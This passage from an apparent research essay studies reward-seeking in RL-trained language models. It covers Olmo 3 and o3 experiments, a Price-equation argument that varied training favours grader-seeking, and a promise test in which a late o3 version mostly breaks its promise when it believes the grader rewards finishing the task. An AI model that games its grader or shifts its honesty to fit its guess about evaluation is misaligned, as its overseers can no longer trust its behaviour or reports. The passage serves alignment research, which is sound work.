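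Olmo 3's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, or the planted beliefs may not have affected its behaviour enough. A researcher could tell these apart by training a version of Olmo 3 to please its grader. If the method detected the change in that version, a small gap in the ordinary version would be good evidence that it is not a reward-seeker.

Meinke writes that models now tend to converge on reward-seeking. The o3 results and the signs of grader awareness in other companies' models make this a reasonable concern for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every model trained with some reinforcement learning seeks reward.

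### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model, they would like to know which kinds of training produce it. One approach uses the Price equation mentioned earlier. For a trait that some of a model's answers have and others lack, it gives

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Here, an answer's success is the factor by which training multiplies its probability. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem, and five of them pass. Training multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.1 and each failing answer by 0.9. If four of the passing answers and one of the failing ones contain reasoning about the grader, training raises the share of answers with such reasoning from 50% to (4 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 10, or 53%. If the reasoning were equally common in both groups, its share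 would not change.

The equation holds whether the reasoning helped the answers pass or only accompanied something else that did. The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* showed unrewarded traits spreading in the second way. The paper also applies the equation to small language models, where it tracks traits in both their answers and their internal activity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research call their framework trait selection decomposition, and they verified it on several models and training set-ups. They want to replace verbal arguments about why traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more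 varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose developers have enough computing power for a million attempts, which they divide equally among a number of environments. In each environment, the model can earn reward with a habit that works only there, or by working out what the grader wants. At first it uses the local habit in 1% of attempts and thinks about the grader in 0.01%. Before training changes these rates, the numbers of rewarded uses are:

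| Number of environments | Uses of each local habit | Uses of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

As the number of training environments grows, an AI practices each habit specific to one environment less, but it practices reward-seeking just as much. Training makes rewarded strategies more common, so a strategy that is more common early on will tend to increase its lead.

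If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need 1,000 environments to catch up instead of 100. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward, finds a similar trade-off. Enough variety lets such reasoning dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety required grows by about the same factor with each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

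Varying the training environments is the usual remedy for agents like the one in CoinRun, but it doesn't correct reward-seeking. If developers put the coin in a different place in each level, an agent that always runs right will stop earning the reward. An agent that seeks reward will still earn it, because every environment they add also has a grader.

However, the argument also applies to other behaviors that are useful in many environments, such as doing arithmetic or reading the instructions carefully and following them. If the grader always rewards what the developers intended, variety helps an AI that follows their intentions as much as it helps a reward-seeker. The reward-seeker gains an advantage when the grader rewards something else, as in the 5% of programming tasks with faulty tests. Developers who make training more varied therefore have reason to remove such faults, though a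 very large collection of environments is harder to check.

Developers could test the prediction directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on a few environments and the other on many, and measuring the grader gap in each. They would have to keep the share of faulty tests the same, or they would not know whether the variety of environments or bad grading had caused the difference.

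### Fitting an objective to a model's choices

Researchers could try to infer what a language model is pursuing from its outputs, as inverse reinforcement learning does with people's behaviour. For example, they could ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then use the Bradley-Terry formula to give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. If the utilities predict its answers to new questions, its choices are at least consistent, but the utilities may still not reflect what it pursues.

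The promise test shows how this can go wrong. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, and 13% of the time when it believed the opposite. An analyst who saw only the choices from the first case would give keeping the promise a lead of ln(91 / 9), or 2.3, over breaking it, and conclude that the model values its word. In the second case the lead would be −1.9, and the analyst would conclude that the model prefers to break its word.

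A better model of the choice has two parts. One is a fixed lean towards keeping the promise, whatever the model believes about the grader. The other is the pull of the grader's preference, which is positive when the grader rewards honesty and negative when it rewards finishing the task:

lead for keeping the promise = fixed lean ± pull of the grader

For the late version, the two equations are 2.3 = lean + pull and −1.9 = lean − pull. Solving them for both versions gives:

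| Version of o3 | Fixed lean towards keeping the promise | Pull of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Late | 0.21 | 2.11 |

On this reading, the early version's choices depended more on the fixed lean, and the late version's depended almost entirely on the grader. But two numbers can fit any two rates exactly, so the good fit is not evidence for this reading. The grader's pull is also only relative to the leadership's, because the two always wanted opposite things. The fixed lean combines any value the model places on honesty with the wish to finish the task and the effect of reading thousands of documents about honesty, so it doesn't measure how much the model values honesty.

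Researchers who fit utilities to a model's choices could remove some effects of wording by asking about the same outcomes in many different settings and trusting only the values that stay the same. But if a reward-seeking model always believed that a grader was scoring its answers, it would give the same approved answers in every setting and appear to have stable values. As with Alice and the donut shop, researchers cannot separate what the agent wants from how it decides by looking at its choices alone.

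Researchers can at least check whether fitted utilities still predict a model's choices when its beliefs change. They could fit the utilities to one copy's choices, then use them to predict the choices of a copy with the opposite belief about the grader. In the promise test, this method would predict that the early version keeps its promise 76% of the time, but the actual figure was 60%. For the late version, it would predict 91%, but the actual figure was 13%.
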